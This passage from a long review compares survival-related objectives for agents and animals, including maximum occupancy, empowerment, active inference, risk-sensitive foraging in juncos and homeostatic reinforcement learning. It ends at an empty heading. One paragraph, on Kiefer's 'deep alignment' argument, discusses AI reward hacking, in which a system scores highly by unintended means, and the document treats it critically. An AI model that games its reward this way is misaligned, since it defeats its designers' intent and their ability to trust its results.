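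With few exceptions, agents that sought information gain, meaning large updates to their model of the world, did best at discovering states and learning the rules. Agents that sought novelty, meaning states they had rarely visited, did best at spreading their visits. Another objective usually spread visits better than maximum occupancy did, even though the name "maximum occupancy" suggests something close to that goal. The ranking of the six objectives depended strongly on the environment and the measure, but a combination of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures.

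These results don't directly contradict the ones from the small grid. The agents in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations started out knowing nothing about how their world worked, whereas the agents on the grid knew all the rules and everything else except the current state of the food. The three main measures concern exploration, and a maximum-occupancy agent isn't supposed to explore regardless of the danger to its life. Gruaz and colleagues also used their program to find environments where agents with different objectives would explore as differently as possible, so that experimenters could test people and animals in them.

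## What the objectives assume about the agent, its boundary and its death

In all these simulated worlds, the modeller decided in advance that a dead agent stays where it fell and has only one action, which changes nothing. A real corpse rots, feeds other animals and ends up scattered through the soil.

### A corpse that keeps changing

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer uses this difference to object to maximum occupancy. The objection is that an agent that seeks to maximize entropy should seek death, because a dead body drifts towards thermal equilibrium, the most disordered state available.

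The objection depends on β, the weight that a maximum-occupancy agent gives to unpredictable states. Suppose β is 1, so that states count as much as actions. A living agent always has four actions, each with a certain effect, and earns at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step. A dead agent has only one action, but at each step its remains move at random to one of *n* equally likely configurations, which earns ln *n*. With five configurations that is 1.61 nats, so death is worth more than life. If one action leads to each, the odds in favour of death are

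$$\left(\frac{n}{4}\right)^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)} \text{ to } 1.$$

When γ is 0.9, the agent chooses death 7% of the time with three configurations, half the time with four and 88% of the time with five. A higher γ protected the agent when death was quiet, but now it makes the agent more likely to choose death. With five configurations and a γ of 0.99, the agent almost always does.

Death becomes attractive only if the number of configurations exceeds 4^(1/β), so a smaller β requires more of them. The threshold is 16 when β is 0.5 and about 100 when β is 0.3, the value in the noisy-room experiment. If β is 0, no number of configurations makes death attractive.

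The other objectives are less exposed to this problem. A survival-reward agent gets nothing for a dead step, however much its body changes. Empowerment is also zero, because the agent's actions have no influence on how its body decays. For active inference in a fully observed world, the penalty depends on how the modeller assigns preferences to the configurations of a dead body. If death as a whole has a preferred probability of one in a million, shared equally among the configurations, the penalty is 13.8 nats per dead step regardless of their number. If each configuration has a preferred probability of one in a million, the penalty for a corpse with a thousand equally likely configurations is only 6.9 nats per step.

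Defenders of maximum occupancy can set β to 0, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did in most of their simulations, but this gives up half of the original goal of occupying both states and actions.

A better defence is that much of the world's disorder continues whether or not the agent is alive. In the grid world of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, the two food sources keep filling and emptying after the agent starves. If the agent could always see them and β were 1, these changes would be worth 1.0 nats per step to the agent whether it was alive or dead, and a living agent could also vary its actions. Death could therefore be attractive only because of the extra randomness that dying creates.

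Kiefer also infers a high return too quickly from a state of high entropy. The maximum-occupancy return adds up how unpredictable each state is given the one before it, which can be low even when the body could eventually end up in almost any configuration. For example, a corpse might have a thousand configurations arranged in a ring and move one place left or right at random at each step. In the long run its configuration has an entropy of 6.9 nats, but each step contributes only 0.69, half of what the living agent gets. Death gives a higher return than life only if the remains are less predictable from moment to moment than a living creature and its choices. At the scale of molecules both are extremely unpredictable, and it isn't obvious which is more so.

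The modeller can also stipulate that nothing after death counts towards the agent's objective. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote do this by setting the value of every state with zero energy to zero, because the episode has ended and the agent can generate no more paths. This is a reasonable way to model an agent's own future, but using it means accepting Kiefer's main point that somebody has to separate the agent from the world before "its own future" means anything.

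Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, suggests why creatures avoid death even if the universe as a whole tends towards disorder. A living body sits in a local minimum of free energy, like a ball in a hollow on a hillside that would have to roll uphill before it could reach lower ground. This could explain why a creature that responds only to the local slope of free energy avoids death. It doesn't explain why a maximum-occupancy agent would, because that agent looks far ahead and would accept a brief rise in free energy for a larger fall later.

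### Where the agent ends

The agent's boundary is easy to draw in a simulation because the programmer lists which variables are its actions. Empowerment and maximum occupancy both start from such a list. Friston's free-energy principle is instead supposed to let researchers find the boundary in the system's behaviour, by looking for a Markov blanket.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. Suppose a burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" contains its causes (burglar and cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). The surge belongs there because, if the alarm is ringing, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. Anyone who knows all four can learn nothing more about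 whether anything moved from the rest of the network, such as a phone call from a neighbour who heard the alarm.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) accuse Friston and many of his followers of mistaking the Markov blanket, a statistical tool, for a part of the world. They compare it to a contour line, which helps a map describe a mountain but isn't on the mountain itself. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and argue that the success of Pearl blankets is no evidence for Friston blankets.

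They trace the change to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a fluid and exerted short-range forces on one another. Friston recorded which particles affected which, picked the eight most strongly connected as the "internal" ones and then worked out their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since particles that only affect their neighbours will have their neighbours as a blanket. The result also depended on several choices. Friston could have picked more or fewer than eight particles, and he counted electrochemical influences but left out the simulation's Newtonian forces.

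Their own example is the knee-jerk reflex. Both a command from the patient's brain and a tap from the doctor's hammer can activate the spinal neurons that move the leg. A variable's Markov blanket includes the other causes of its effects, so the blanket of the brain's command includes the hammer, which would make the hammer part of the patient's boundary. Starting from the spinal neurons leads to the same problem, because their blanket includes a kick from someone else that moves the leg directly.

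A modeller could remove the hammer from the blanket by adding the stretched tendon to the diagram as a separate variable between the hammer and the neurons. But this would move the blanket without any change in the patient. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a blanket can't settle where an agent really ends, because using it this way requires an independent reason to prefer one diagram to another.

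Some writers define death as the loss of the Markov blanket. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, wrote in 2017 that the agent disappears if its Markov blanket breaks down. If the blanket depends on the diagram, the time of death does too. A fresh corpse also has an inside, an outside and a skin between them, so a coarse enough diagram might give it the same blanket it had when alive.

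Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one kind of Markov blanket, which appears in two mathematical settings. He compares it to the number 1. No natural number lies between 1 and 2, but infinitely many real numbers do. In his view the free-energy principle is a piece of physics and is not a claim about what ultimately exists. Scientists can treat all their models, including models of an organism's boundary, as useful fictions and still check which fits the evidence best.

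That answers the charge of confusion, but Bruineberg and colleagues had already said that this reading is less interesting as well as less problematic. They contrast it with a 2019 work in which Ramstead and others described their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems as "ontological", meaning about what exists. Ramstead says that Bruineberg and colleagues misunderstood the work, and that it only proposed scientific models of boundaries. If so, a researcher must pick out an agent before using the blanket to describe it.

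Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, object to a sharp division between treating the blanket as a useful fiction and treating it as a real boundary, and see a range of positions between the two. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues, claiming that Friston blankets would not serve their intended purpose even if one accepted them as a theoretical construct. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that an agent has to represent its own boundary to tell what its actions cause, which puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". This argument is close to Kiefer's claim that an entropy seeker needs a "sense of self" before it has any reason to avoid death.

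Researchers also disagree about whether every interesting system has a blanket. Raja and colleagues (2021) argued that some don't, and that the free-energy principle therefore can't cover them. A candle flame is a difficult case because its edge keeps shifting and its material is constantly replaced. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers that essentially all systems with enough variables have a blanket, if one accepts "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. This keeps the principle general, but it also makes the blanket useless as a sign of life, because a large enough dead system would have one too.

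Bruineberg and colleagues criticise the attempt to derive an agent, and its interest in survival, from the mere fact that something exists. Their criticism doesn't apply to the active-inference agents in the simulations, whose modellers chose the actions and observations by hand, and they don't object to using Markov blankets within such models.

### Learning what kills without dying

Even if an agent has a clear boundary and nothing happens after its death, it still needs to know which states to avoid. The grid agents of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote have to work out where the food is, but they know from the start that they die at zero energy, because their designers wrote this into the rules.

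An agent can't learn which states are fatal by dying in them. If it treats each escape as evidence of safety, it may come to believe that it is safe, as AIXI does. If no designer supplies the knowledge of which states are fatal, the agent must get it some other way.

For animals, evolution is the obvious source. Individuals that lacked a useful fear died more often, so their deaths shaped what later generations inherited, although no individual learned anything from its own death. This is slow when a danger is rare, and a danger that appeared last year won't have had any effect yet. Suppose one animal in a thousand has an inherited aversion to a poisonous berry, the berry kills 1% of the others before they can breed, and offspring always match their parents. The aversion takes about 690 generations to spread to half the population, or about 31 if the berry kills 20%.

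Reinforcement learning achieves something similar by restarting the simulation. When a simulated robot falls over, the episode ends and the training program adjusts the policy before the next attempt. The robot in that episode learns nothing from its death, but the program keeps the data. If an action kills the robot once in a thousand tries on average, the program needs about 3,000 episodes with one try each to have a 95% chance of recording at least one death. A simulation can easily run that many. An animal has only one life, although it can sometimes watch another die and infer that it faces the same danger.

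Near misses can help a single agent if its condition worsens gradually. For example, a creature's legs might respond to every command when it has ten units of energy, half of them when it has five and a fifth when it has two. The creature could reasonably guess that they will respond to none at zero. An agent that seeks empowerment would then have a reason to eat, even if nobody had told it about death. A survival-reward agent would get no such warning from its reward, which stays at 1 until the last step. A maximum-occupancy agent with β set to 0 would notice the decline only if its set of available actions excluded commands that no longer work.

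Free-energy theories are well suited to gradual decline because the agent only has to expect a normal temperature or level of blood sugar, and doesn't have to represent death. Kiefer makes the assumption explicit in his work on deep alignment, where he says that such an agent could come to avoid death if states far outside its normal range precede it. This is true of hunger but not of falling off a cliff, since a person one step from the edge still has a normal temperature and plenty of blood sugar. To avoid falling, the agent has to predict what lies beyond the edge, which it can't do from the state of its own body.

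### Whether anything is at stake

Even an agent that knows exactly what would kill it may have nothing to lose. The energy of a simulated agent on a grid is a number in a computer's memory, and the program keeps running when that number reaches zero. A programmer could move the point of death from zero to five by changing one line of code, and the rest of the program would still work.

Enactivism, the view that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves going, treats this as a fundamental difference. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) starts from autonomy, the property that van Es and Kirchhoff used to separate mice from pebbles. A living thing is autonomous in that its processes keep one another going. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds in the molecules that help build it. Such a network of processes is precarious because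 it must keep producing itself or die.

On this view, things can be good or bad for a bacterium without anyone assigning them a score, because food helps the network continue and poison interferes with it. An organism also needs what enactivists call adaptivity, the ability to notice that it is heading towards danger and change course in time. A bacterium does this when it swims towards nutrients and away from toxins. This is the same idea as the viability kernel, except that the organism itself maintains the limits it has to stay within.

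Engineers have found it hard to build machines that produce their own parts, so some have tried to build robots whose habits sustain themselves. In these robots, a pattern of sensing and moving continues because the robot keeps performing it. Kiverstein and colleagues think such "sensorimotor autonomy" could give a robot values of its own. But the habit is then the thing that survives or perishes, and it can persist while it damages the body, as human addictions show.

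Enactivists disagree about whether the free-energy principle can describe any of this. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argue in *Laying down a forking path* that it can't, and Kiverstein and colleagues present their argument in order to answer it. Over their histories, organisms pass into new forms of order that nobody could have predicted, as in embryonic growth, metamorphosis or learning a skill. A system that returns to a steady state keeps no trace of how it got there. A caterpillar that stayed within the states usual for caterpillars would never become a butterfly, and by that standard metamorphosis would look much like death.

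A defender could use a distribution over the whole life cycle, in which becoming a butterfly is normal. This works for caterpillars because earlier generations went through the change. It helps less with a change that is new to the species, such as the first time two organisms form a lasting partnership.

Kiverstein and colleagues answer that a system can revisit its usual states on average without ever settling into one, as patterns of coordination form and dissolve. The past can continue to affect such "metastable" systems. They think active inference could model these systems but say that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet built the models. They respond similarly to Aguilera and colleagues' objection about symmetry, saying that the free-energy principle is general enough to describe real agents at least approximately.

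They also accept that the principle applies to things with nothing at stake, such as pendulums and the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. They call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, the system chooses actions according to the free energy it expects in the future. Their example is a simulated bacterium, built by Alexander Tschantz and others, that learned to swim towards food this way. This distinguishes systems that plan from those that don't, but a system can plan without having anything at stake. The simulated bacterium counts as adaptive, yet its program would have kept running just as well if it had never found food.

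Kiefer's *On the possibility of deep alignment* attributes the difference between simulated agents and organisms to their hardware. A digital computer works by suppressing physical fluctuations, so that each component is reliably a 0 or a 1. Any randomness in a simulated agent comes from the program, and significant fluctuations in the hardware would make the agent crash. Kiefer argues that in a living thing, the body's fluctuations are part of how it believes, wants and acts. He calls this "mortal computation", a term for information processing that can't outlive the physical system that carries it out. A program that calculates free energy and picks the action with the lowest score is therefore not governed by free energy in the way an organism is.

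He compares the digital agent to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire is real, but the message depends only on the pattern of light and dark, so electric bulbs would work as well. Making the agent's goal more lifelike doesn't help, because a program designed to keep its simulated temperature steady still runs on hardware that works the same whatever that temperature is.

Kiefer applies this to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He argues that if a system can't value anything, people can only make it look aligned, and they shouldn't trust the appearance to last in new situations. He sees reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score highly, as a symptom of this. A simpler explanation is that the designer rewarded the wrong thing, and people do something similar, since Kiefer himself discusses those who stimulate their own pleasure centres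 with drugs. A more direct test would be to run the same objective on digital hardware and on hardware that uses physical noise, and see whether only the digital version reward hacks. Kiefer's criterion is also very broad. He accepts that it makes plankton deeply aligned with humans, although they don't agree with us about anything in particular.

He doesn't rule out artificial agents altogether. He says that replacing a program's random numbers with ones from a physical source would be a first step, and that computers that use thermal noise to represent uncertainty could be enough on a small scale. A noisy chip plugged into the mains might meet his condition but not the enactivists', because nothing it does affects whether it continues to exist. A robot with an ordinary digital computer that has to find its own charging point does risk something by its choices, though if it fails, its parts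 won't fall apart and someone can recharge it later.

A biologist can predict where a mouse will go by using a simulated mouse that is in no danger. A digital program can move as a real mouse would if its objective and its model of the world are right. The enactivists and Kiefer are instead asking why survival matters to the mouse.

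## Foraging and bodily regulation as tests of survival objectives

Survival objectives make their sharpest predictions when an animal is close to starving. Suppose a small bird can feed once more before a winter night. It can take 8 units of food for certain, or gamble on getting 0 or 16 at even odds. If it needs 10 units to survive the night, it will die if it takes the 8 but has a 50% chance of survival if it gambles, so it should gamble. If it needs 6, the certain 8 units are enough and gambling adds a 50% risk of death, so it should take the 8. Both options average 8 units, so a bird that maximised its average intake would have no preference in either case.

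All the objectives compared so far predict that a bird will gamble when it needs 10 units and take the safe option when it needs 6. When the need is 10, the gamble gives a survival-reward agent half the value of living on average, and an empowerment agent half a living bird's empowerment, while the safe option gives both agents nothing. An active-inference agent that assigns death a preferred probability of one in a million seeks the lowest score, and it scores certain death at 13.8 nats, the gamble at 6.2 and certain survival at zero. A maximum-occupancy agent with a γ of 0.9 and four actions at every future step prefers the gamble by 512 to 1 when it needs 10 units, and the safe option by 512 to 1 when it needs 6.

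### The energy-budget rule

Biologists call foraging risk-sensitive when an animal's choices depend on how much its possible rewards vary. "Risk" here means this variability, not danger from predators. A risk-averse animal prefers a constant reward to a variable one with the same average, and a risk-prone animal prefers the variable one.

Stephens turned the bird's problem into a general rule in 1981, which Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, set out in symbols. A bird has reserves *x*<sub>0</sub>, gains an average of *g* per hour, and has *s* hours left before dusk, when it needs at least *x*<sub>s</sub> to survive the night. If it feeds many times, its total gain roughly follows a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ, so

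$$P(\text{survive})=\Phi\left(\frac{x_0+gs-x_s}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. When the bird expects to fall short, the fraction is negative and a larger σ brings it closer to zero, which helps. When the bird expects a surplus, a larger σ does harm. For example, a bird that expects to end the day 5 units short has a 16% chance of surviving if σ is 5 and a 31% chance if σ is 10. If it expects to end 5 units above the threshold, its chances are 84% and 69%.

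Under the energy-budget rule, an animal is risk-prone when its energy budget is negative and risk-averse when it is positive. In Stephens's model, a bird chooses one option for the whole day. Houston and John McNamara developed state-dependent models, in which the animal can choose again whenever its reserves or the time left have changed. The modeller starts at dusk, when survival is worth 1 and starvation 0, and works backwards to find the best choice for every combination of reserves and time.

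Suppose a bird needs 14 units of food to survive and has three meals left, each of which can be a certain 4 units or an even chance of 0 or 8. Three safe meals bring only 12 units, so the bird starves. If it gambles at all three, it survives if it wins at least twice, a 50% chance. If it can choose before each meal, its best policy is to gamble first, then switch to the safe option after a win or keep gambling after a loss. After a win, it needs 6 more units and can get them safely. After a loss, it has to win both remaining gambles, a 25% chance. Its overall chance of survival is therefore 62.5%.

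At dusk, the value of a bird's energy reserves is all-or-nothing, because they either reach the threshold for surviving the night or they don't. Halfway through the day, the value of energy rises along an S-shaped curve, since a bird slightly below the threshold still has a good chance of surviving the night and one far below it has a poor chance. If the bird has many more nights to survive, energy above tonight's threshold is also valuable, because starting tomorrow with almost no reserves is dangerous. Each extra unit adds less value than the one before, which favours caution in a bird that already has enough energy for tonight.

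### Juncos that gambled

Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam ran the first direct test in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds from North America. The same birds preferred constant rewards when they could expect to get enough food for the day and variable rewards when they couldn't. Caraco repeated the test in more detail with a related species in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981).

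In an aviary at 10°C with ten hours of light, a dark-eyed junco ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady. It ate 163 of these in the first hour and a half, after which Caraco took the food away, so it needed 602 more by the end of the day. For a positive energy budget, he waited an hour and then fed the bird 120 seeds an hour, which would total 900. For a negative budget, he waited four hours and fed it 60 an hour, which would total only 270. For a balanced budget, he waited two hours and fed it 90 an hour.

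Each test began with 24 trials in which only one of the two feeding stations was available at a time, so that the bird could learn what each offered. One station always gave the same number of seeds, such as 4, and the other gave either a smaller or a larger number with equal probability, such as 0 or 8. The bird then chose between the stations 25 times, and Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

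| Energy budget | Tests | Constant preferred | Variable preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The switch is striking, although all 84 tests came from four birds. It is less clear that gambling could have helped them. No variable reward was more than twice the constant one, so at the same pace of feeding, a junco on a negative budget that won every gamble would have got at most 540 seeds, short of the 602 it needed to keep its weight steady. A bird with some fat could survive on less, so the shortfall alone doesn't show that gambling was useless.

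But the experimenters also made the bird wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, point out that this kept its rate of intake the same whichever station it chose. A junco that calculated its chances correctly would have had nothing to gain from the variable station. The results fit better with a tendency to gamble that evolved in places where gambling helped, and that the birds still followed in the aviary.

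Because the waits were unequal, the variable station varied in delay as well as in the number of seeds. Animals usually prefer variable delays, which might explain some of the choices of the variable station. It can't easily explain the switch, because the well-fed juncos faced unequal waits too and mostly chose the constant station. In 1990, Caraco and others avoided the problem by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between four seeds and an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the constant four at 19°C and the variable reward at 1°C, when keeping warm takes more energy, though some birds showed no clear preference in the cold.

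Caraco's paper also mentions a reviewer's objection that an animal in a permanently poor environment might not behave like one that suddenly runs short. The first animal might do better to use less energy and stay cautious. The energy-budget rule leaves out this option because the bird can choose only between two food sources.

### Most later tests found no switch

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, including bees, fish, birds and mammals. In 19 of them, experimenters varied the amount of food and changed the animals' energy budgets. Fourteen found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch from clear risk aversion to clear risk proneness. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true success rate was lower, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. They also thought that some failures were published only because the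 researchers argued afterwards that they should not have expected a switch.

Support weakened as more results came in. In a 2013 review that Houston and Rosenström cite, Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies.

Animals nearly always prefer the variable option when the delay before food varies instead of the amount, and their energy budget makes little difference. In *Starlings' Preferences for Predictable and Unpredictable Delays to Food*, Bateson and Kacelnik (1997) found that starlings preferred variable delays on both positive and negative energy budgets. State-dependent models predict that the best response to variable delays depends on reserves and the time left, so these results also count against the survival explanation.

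Some of the failures may come from experiments on animals that were never in danger. Pigeons can live for a long time at 80% of their normal weight, where psychologists often keep them, so that weight does not necessarily mean a negative budget. Kacelnik and Bateson found that pigeons kept at 80 or 85% of their normal weight were risk-averse in two experiments, risk-prone in three and indifferent in three, with no obvious difference in procedure to explain the mixed results.

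Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, 2015) defend a gradual version of the rule, in which an animal needs to be sensitive to risk only when its expected reserves are near the threshold. The formula above shows why. If the bird expects to end the day 50 units above the threshold, changing σ from 5 to 10 raises its risk of starving by about three in ten million, which would hardly affect natural selection. Lim and colleagues say that their version fits the evidence better, including results that seemed to contradict the original rule. It is also harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no switch can conclude that the animals were too far from the threshold. A strict test would need an independent measurement of the threshold.

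### Explanations that don't involve starvation

Many animals may respond to variability because of how they remember rewards. In scalar utility theory, an animal's memory of a reward has a random error proportional to the size of the reward. The animal recalls a value for each option and picks the larger. Suppose one option always gives 4 seeds, the other gives 2 or 6, and the typical error is 40% of the amount, an estimate for starlings. Because larger amounts are remembered less precisely, the animal recalls the 6 as less than the 4 more often than it recalls the 2 as more than the 4, so it picks the variable option only 44% of the time. With delays, where smaller is better, the same errors make it pick the variable option 56% of the time.

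Scalar utility theory reproduces the common pattern of aversion to variable amounts and preference for variable delays, without any reference to survival. But it always predicts aversion to a variable option that has two equally likely amounts and the same average as the fixed option. Houston and Rosenström list 17 results that contradict this prediction, from pigeons, rats, monkeys, apes, humans and Siberian jays. The theory also doesn't explain why hunger should change an animal's preference. In 1996, Kacelnik and Bateson thought that only risk-sensitive foraging theory explained this.

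Learning can also produce a preference for or against variability. Suppose an option has given nothing ten times and then two seeds ten times. Its average is one seed, but an animal that gives more weight to recent meals will remember it as close to two, or as close to nothing if the order is reversed. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* (2010) describes simple rules that work well in natural foraging and, as a by-product, lead animals to prefer constant amounts and variable delays in experiments. Drinking time alone may explain some bees' preferences. It rises less than proportionally with the volume of nectar, so flowers with variable volumes can give a higher rate of intake even when the average volume is the same.

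The order of an animal's choices is a better test of a survival objective than its overall preference. In the three-meal example, the best policy was to keep gambling after a loss and play safe after a win. Houston and Rosenström confirm that the energy-budget rule never predicts leaving the variable option after a loss. Rats tend to choose a variable option again after a good outcome, and in experiments, monkeys and people have both stayed with an option after a win and left it after a loss. One would expect this pattern from an animal that judges an option by its latest result.

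Other evidence suggests that surviving the night isn't all that matters. Rufous hummingbirds given three options with the same average reward preferred the moderately variable one. Houston and Rosenström explain this with two thresholds, one for survival and a higher one for reproduction. Suppose survival is worth 5 and reproduction another 2. A constant reward that lies between the thresholds is worth 5. A moderately variable reward never leads to starvation and reaches the higher threshold half the time, so it is worth 6. A highly variable reward also reaches the higher threshold half the time but leads to starvation the other half, so it is worth 3.5. An agent rewarded only for survival would be indifferent between the constant and moderately variable rewards.

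Even pea plants may respond to variability. In a 2016 experiment, researchers divided each plant's roots between a pot with constant nutrients and one with variable nutrients. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce and fewer when nutrients were plentiful. The researchers linked this to the energy-budget rule, but Houston and Rosenström doubt that the rule applies to a growing plant. A bird's chance of surviving the night depends on the total it has eaten, while a plant's growth also depends on when the nutrients arrived.

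### Rewarding the return to a set point

A bird near starvation has a single threshold to reach, but animals also regulate temperature, water, salt and much else while they are in no immediate danger. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed homeostatic reinforcement learning, which derives rewards from this regulation. Each bodily variable has a set point, and the animal's drive, *D*, measures how far its body is from all of them. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

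$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

Suppose energy is the only variable and the drive *D* is the square of its distance from the set point. An animal that is 10 units short and eats 4 reduces its drive from 100 to 36, for a reward of 64. If it is 4 units short, the same meal brings a reward of 16. If it is 2 units short, the meal takes it 2 units past the set point and brings no reward. The value of food therefore depends on hunger, even though the designer hasn't assigned food any value.

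Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks these rewards also keeps its body stable. The discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1}) = D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t.$$

Each later drive appears twice on the left, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next, and collecting the two terms gives the right-hand side. The animal can't change its present drive, *D*<sub>0</sub>, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of its future drives. The proof requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, the rewards over any period add up to the initial drive minus the final one, so an animal that returned to its set point after a long famine would earn the same total reward as one that returned at once.

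The theory also explains why animals sometimes disturb their own bodies before an expected change. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature. Rats that repeatedly receive it after a familiar cue learn to counteract the drop, and they gradually lose this response if the alcohol stops. Suppose the drug lowers the temperature by 2 degrees. A rat that does nothing goes from a drive of 0 to a drive of 4. A rat that warms itself by 1 degree beforehand has a drive of 1 both before and after the drug takes effect. It accepts a small loss to avoid a larger one. An animal that corrected only present errors would not warm itself in advance.

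Naoto Yoshida and colleagues used rewards of this kind to train neural networks that control simulated bodies, and the trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state. But the simulated occupancy agents in the four rooms also ate more often when their energy stores were small, and an agent rewarded for survival would do the same. If a hungry animal works harder for food, that is evidence that its energy state affects its behaviour, but it doesn't show which of these objectives, if any, the animal has.

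A homeostatic agent can treat death differently from the other agents. If its rewards stop when it dies, its total reward is the same as if its drive had stayed at its last value forever. The agent is therefore penalized for starving to death, which leaves it far from its set point, but not for being killed by a hawk while perfectly fed and warm, when its drive is zero. The modeller can correct this by assigning a high drive to a dead body, which again means specifying that death is bad.

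The same choice determines whether the agent takes the bird's gamble. Suppose the set point is the 10 units the bird needs to last the night. If it takes the safe 8 units, it ends 2 short, with a drive of 4. If it gambles, it ends either 10 short or 6 over, with an average drive of 68, so it takes the safe option and starves. If the modeller instead gives starvation a drive of 1,000, the safe option leads to a drive of 1,000 and the gamble to an average of 518, so the bird gambles.

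## Exploration, reproduction and self-sacrifice

Every survival theory predicts that a hungry animal will look for food. Animals that explore when they are well fed, or do something that kills them, are harder to explain.

### Players who kept their options open

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) tested empowerment on three weeks of records from the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. They can use anything they make in later combinations. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. The records cover 29,493 players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations and ended with 51 elements each on average.

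Brändle and colleagues measured an element's empowerment by how many other elements it can help make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one, a UFO. The main rival explanation was that players prefer elements they have rarely used. Players don't know the rules in advance, so the researchers approximated their guesses with neural networks. These used the meanings of the elements' names to predict which pairs would combine and what they would make.

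The researchers then compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the player could have chosen. In a logistic regression, the coefficient was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for rarely used elements. Each extra unit of the empowerment score therefore multiplied the odds of a choice by about 1.46. The strongest influence, with a coefficient of 1.76, was players' tendency to reuse elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves unsuccessful elements on the screen. Controlling for this habit barely changed the effect of empowerment.

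A more serious complication is that a pair that makes nothing can't be empowering, so a player who only wants to make something new will also appear to seek empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful pairs only with other successful pairs, and failed pairs only with other failed pairs, the coefficient for empowerment fell to between 0.06 and 0.08. When they instead controlled for the predicted chance of success, it was 0.12 or 0.13. The preference for empowering elements therefore seems real but much weaker than the first estimate.

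The researchers also paid people to play a simplified version of the game. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 among the 97 players who saw the elements' usual names and pictures, and −0.05 among the 98 who saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures. This drop is expected if players seek empowerment, since they can't seek options they can't foresee. But the same change would also defeat any other strategy that depends on knowing what the elements are, such as setting out to make a solar cell. Brändle and colleagues mention such goals as an alternative they haven't tested.

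These players also earned ten cents for each new element, so empowering elements could bring them more money. The players in the original records had no such incentive.

Nothing in the game corresponds to death, because players never lose an element. The results therefore show that people seek options, but don't show whether they avoid losing them. The results also don't distinguish empowerment from maximum occupancy. "Human" and "alien" add the same number of possible pairs at first, but "human" leads to more elements, and so more pairs, later. A far-sighted maximum-occupancy agent would therefore prefer "human" too.

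### Twenty objectives and nine flies

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared many more objectives using recordings of nine fruit flies. Each fly walked on a floating ball in the dark with its head fixed. The team that made the recordings had found that activity in one brain region gave some indication of whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

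Kutscher and colleagues trained simulated flies with 20 different objectives and no other reward, then put them on a simulated ball. Every tenth of a second, each fly chose between walking forward, four kinds of turn, stopping and grooming. With nine objectives, at least some of the flies never turned, or turned only one way.

The best match was an objective called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need". An agent with this objective learns a set of skills, each a different way of behaving, and maximises

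$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S,Z),$$

where *Z* is the skill in use, *S* is what the agent senses and *A* is its action. The first term is large if an observer could tell from the agent's situation which skill it was using. The second is the entropy of its actions within a skill. Kutscher and colleagues describe the first idea as empowerment applied to whole policies instead of single actions. The second term closely resembles what a maximum-occupancy agent seeks when β is 0.

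Brain activity predicted a real fly's next turn with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for its movements alone. For the simulated DIAYN flies, internal activity gave 82.1% accuracy and movements alone gave 74.7%. In both cases, predictions from internal activity were about 1.1 times as accurate as those from movement. DIAYN also came closest to matching the wide range of left and right biases among the real flies.

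The 20 objectives included four versions of empowerment, and none of the four matched the flies as well overall as DIAYN did. But the study doesn't show whether varied actions would be enough without distinguishable skills, and a test of maximum occupancy would require that comparison. The flies on the ball also had no food to find and no predator to escape, so the data can't show how they would balance exploration against survival.

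### What maximum occupancy claims about animals

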